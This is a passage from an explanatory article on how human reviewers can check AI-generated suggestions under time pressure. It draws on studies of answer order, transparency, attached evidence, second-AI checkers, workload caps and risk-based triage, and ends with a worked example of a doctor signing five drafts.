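| Doctor, before seeing the AI | 75% | – |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (p = 0.026). The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later revised them, so their improvement may come partly from taking a second look.

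This result seems to be only weak evidence against having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice. Answering first is meant to protect people when the advice is bad, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial tested that only through the AI's own occasional mistakes. The AI also outscored the unaided doctors, so seeing its advice early was likely to help. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

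Answering first added 57 seconds per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. A doctor can spare that time in a ten-minute diagnosis, but a reviewer with a queue of 200 items cannot. If the hypothetical reviewer spends 30 seconds forming her own view of each item, she uses 100 minutes and has time for only 36 full checks instead of 56. She then catches more errors overall only if her glances catch at least 29% of errors instead of 20%.

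There is some evidence that making a judgment before seeing the automated advice still protects people under time pressure. In Swaroop's puzzles, timers raised overreliance much less among people who answered first. In Rieger and Manzey's first luggage experiment, time pressure did not worsen the performance of people who got the advice after their inspection.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians, who had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The AI's recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view. Participants made more correct decisions with the recommendations than without AI and took no longer, even though some recommendations were wrong. A display that only organised the patient's information did not significantly improve their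 decisions. The researchers did not test showing the same recommendations at the start, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the late timing helped.

### More transparency does not replace time

A more transparent tool shows how it reached its suggestion, which should help a hurried reviewer spot its errors. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated choice of vehicle. The more transparent display made their decisions more accurate, but it did not offset the accuracy they lost under the shorter limit.

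Overall accuracy can rise without people catching more of the aid's errors. In the experiment with 131 students, they accepted more of the right advice with the fuller display, decided faster and trusted the aid more, but did not reject more of the wrong advice.

If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed a rain symbol and the aid's graph did not, so a student could find the mistake only by comparing the two herself. Similarly, a radiologist with a well-explained report still has to compare the explanation with the scan. Letting people choose how much detail to see does not solve this problem either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who chose their own level of detail were no more accurate than people with a fixed one.

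### Making each check cheaper

Reviewers check more when checking takes less effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as a suggestion becomes harder to verify. The most direct remedy is to show the evidence for a suggestion next to it.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online volunteers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants had five minutes per claim and could open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

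Written explanations partly undid this. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. An explanation is quicker to read than its source, so some people read only the explanation. A drafting tool that puts a summary above each court decision may therefore lead lawyers to open fewer decisions.

Participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of the right ones. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much that access reduced overreliance. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because participants only had to click "do more research" and didn't have to do any. The five-minute limit was fairly generous, since sessions averaged under four minutes per claim, including the questionnaires.

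The format of an explanation also affects how often people follow wrong suggestions. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because radiologists can compare each step with the image, whereas a list looks thorough but gives them nothing to test. By contrast, highlighting text had no notable effect on overreliance among tutors and online volunteers in *AI Knows Best?* (2025).

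Some checks don't need a person. A program can look up all thirty citations in a brief and search each decision for the quoted words. At the rough times given earlier, that saves the lawyer 40 minutes, enough to read two more decisions. The program should use a database of real decisions, because a language model could invent the confirmation as well. It should also display "this case exists" rather than "verified", which a hurried lawyer may take to mean that the case supports her point.

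An automated test does the same for an engineer. Once she has written a test for a failed payment, it runs on every later change with almost no extra work from her.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can read every item in the queue without getting tired, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

If two systems are each wrong on 4% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.16% of items (0.04 × 0.04). At 200 items a day, that is about one item every three days. If the second system instead repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on about 2.1% of items, or about four a day, and a reviewer who trusts their agreement will sign all of them.

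Even systems from different companies are likely to share errors if they learned from the same texts or work from the same incomplete record. A database lookup, a test that runs the code or a sum of the loads on a floor uses different evidence, so it is less likely to share those errors.

A checker can also lose its independence by seeing the first answer. Everett and colleagues had told their AI to analyse each case independently, but some doctors gave it their own diagnoses first. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI answered first. A doctor can get a more independent second opinion by writing down her own answer and keeping it out of the prompt.

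*Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that search code for security holes rely too much on a scanning program's assurances. It tests remedies that researchers first used on people, including having the model give its own answer before it sees the scanner's result.

Before relying on a checker, a department can test it on planted errors and on real errors that its reviewers missed. If the checker catches 90% of the planted errors but only 20% of the missed ones, it mostly duplicates the reviewers' work. The department should also count false alarms, because each one takes time from another check.

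### Changing the load

Unlike these remedies, a cap on the number of items gives reviewers more time for each one. One medical field has had such a cap for decades. US federal rules limit each technician who examines cell samples, such as cervical smears, to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must not use it as a performance target. They must also re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that technicians judged negative.

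Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) studied technicians using an imaging system that picks out the parts of each slide to look at. Accuracy fell significantly when their workload rose above 100 slides a day. This finding supports a cap on workload, and it comes from conditions closer to a real caseload than a ten-second countdown. A department that reads chest scans or reviews code changes would still have to find the right cap by measuring its own catch rate at different workloads.

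In the invented example, two reviewers with 100 items each together let through about 2.1 errors, while one reviewer with 200 lets through 4.8. The second reviewer therefore prevents 2.7 errors in a day, which works out to about three hours of work per error.

If a department caps how many items a reviewer may sign each day but doesn't hire more reviewers, unread work piles up. When 200 items arrive each day and the only reviewer may sign 100, 500 are waiting after five days, and some of the patients affected may be harmed. The department then has to limit what enters the queue or decide openly which items can go out unreviewed.

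Limiting the queue suits software teams best, because they can control how much code their assistants produce. A team might allow each engineer only three AI-written changes awaiting review, and require her to read and test each one before submitting it. She then does some of the checking herself, which gives her a reason to generate less. A hospital can't limit the number of sick patients, but it can wait to switch on another drafting tool until somebody has time to read the drafts.

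In the example, an hour of protected checking time each day allows twelve more full checks, but again only if the reviewer's target falls to make room for it. Otherwise, she will have to rush through the rest of her list. Faster feedback could help her use the hour well, since Shaw and Nave's participants overrode about twice as many wrong answers when they had both immediate feedback and payment for accuracy.

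### Choosing which items to check

When the workload can't change, a reviewer can still spend her time on the riskiest items. The hypothetical reviewer has 200 items, and eight of them (4%) are wrong. She has time to check 56 fully and glances at the other 144. A full check catches 90% of errors, and a glance catches 20%. If she picks the 56 at random, they contain about 28% of the errors, and 4.8 errors get through.

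Suppose a risk score puts 80% of the errors, or 6.4, among the 56. She misses 0.64 of those and 1.28 of the 1.6 errors in the other pile, so only 1.9 get through. That is slightly better than hiring a second reviewer and choosing at random. In general,

errors that pass = 6.4 − 5.6 × share of errors among the 56

The last column of the table shows what happens if she trusts the score enough to sign the other 144 items without looking at them and spend the saved time on other work.

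| Share of errors among the 56 | Errors that pass | Errors that pass if she signs the rest unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 28% (no better than chance) | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 10% (worse than chance) | 5.8 | 7.3 |

A risk score based on an AI's own confidence can be worse than chance if the AI is most confident when it is wrong. A score that is no better than chance does no harm by itself, because a reviewer who chose what to check at random would miss the same number of errors. It does harm when the reviewer skips a check because an item is labeled "low risk".

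She can test the score by spending six of her 56 checks each day on random items from the low-risk pile. If the score is good, this lets through about 0.4 more errors a day. Over 20 working days, she would expect to find about one error in those 120 checks if the score is good and about four if it is useless. Luck could mislead her with numbers this small, so she should keep counting for several months.

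The score should also account for harm. A wrong dose of a blood thinner matters more than a wrong appointment time, even if the time is twice as likely to be wrong.

### Ten minutes and five suggestions

The same approach works on a small scale. Suppose a doctor has ten minutes before her clinic to sign five automated drafts: a new dose of a blood thinner for a patient with kidney disease, a repeat prescription for hay fever tablets, a reply confirming an appointment, a comment on a normal blood test and a summary of a long hospital letter. If she spent two minutes on each, she could not check the blood thinner properly. The steps below combine methods that researchers have mostly tested separately, so the timings are only a guide.

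1. **Sort them (one minute).** She looks at what each draft is for, without reading its reasoning, and asks which could do the most harm and which can wait. The blood thinner comes first. The hospital letter can wait until the afternoon, so she leaves it unsigned.
2. **Write down an answer (one minute).** Before opening the blood thinner draft, she looks at the patient's age, weight and latest kidney result and notes the dose she expects.
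3. **Check that one fully (five minutes).** She compares the draft with the patient's record and a drug reference, not with the software's explanation. She also looks for what the draft leaves out, such as another medicine that raises the risk of bleeding.
4. **Make one outside check on each of the other three (three minutes).** She compares the hay fever tablets with the allergy list, the reply with the appointment diary and the comment with the laboratory's figures. If anything doesn't match, she leaves that draft unsigned too.
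5. **Record what is left.** She marks the unsigned drafts as unread or unresolved, so that a colleague doesn't assume she has approved them.

A lawyer would spend the five minutes on the decision her argument depends on, and an engineer would spend them on the change that affects payments. If two of the five drafts could do serious harm and neither can wait, ten minutes is not enough. The doctor should then start her clinic late or ask a colleague to check one of the two.
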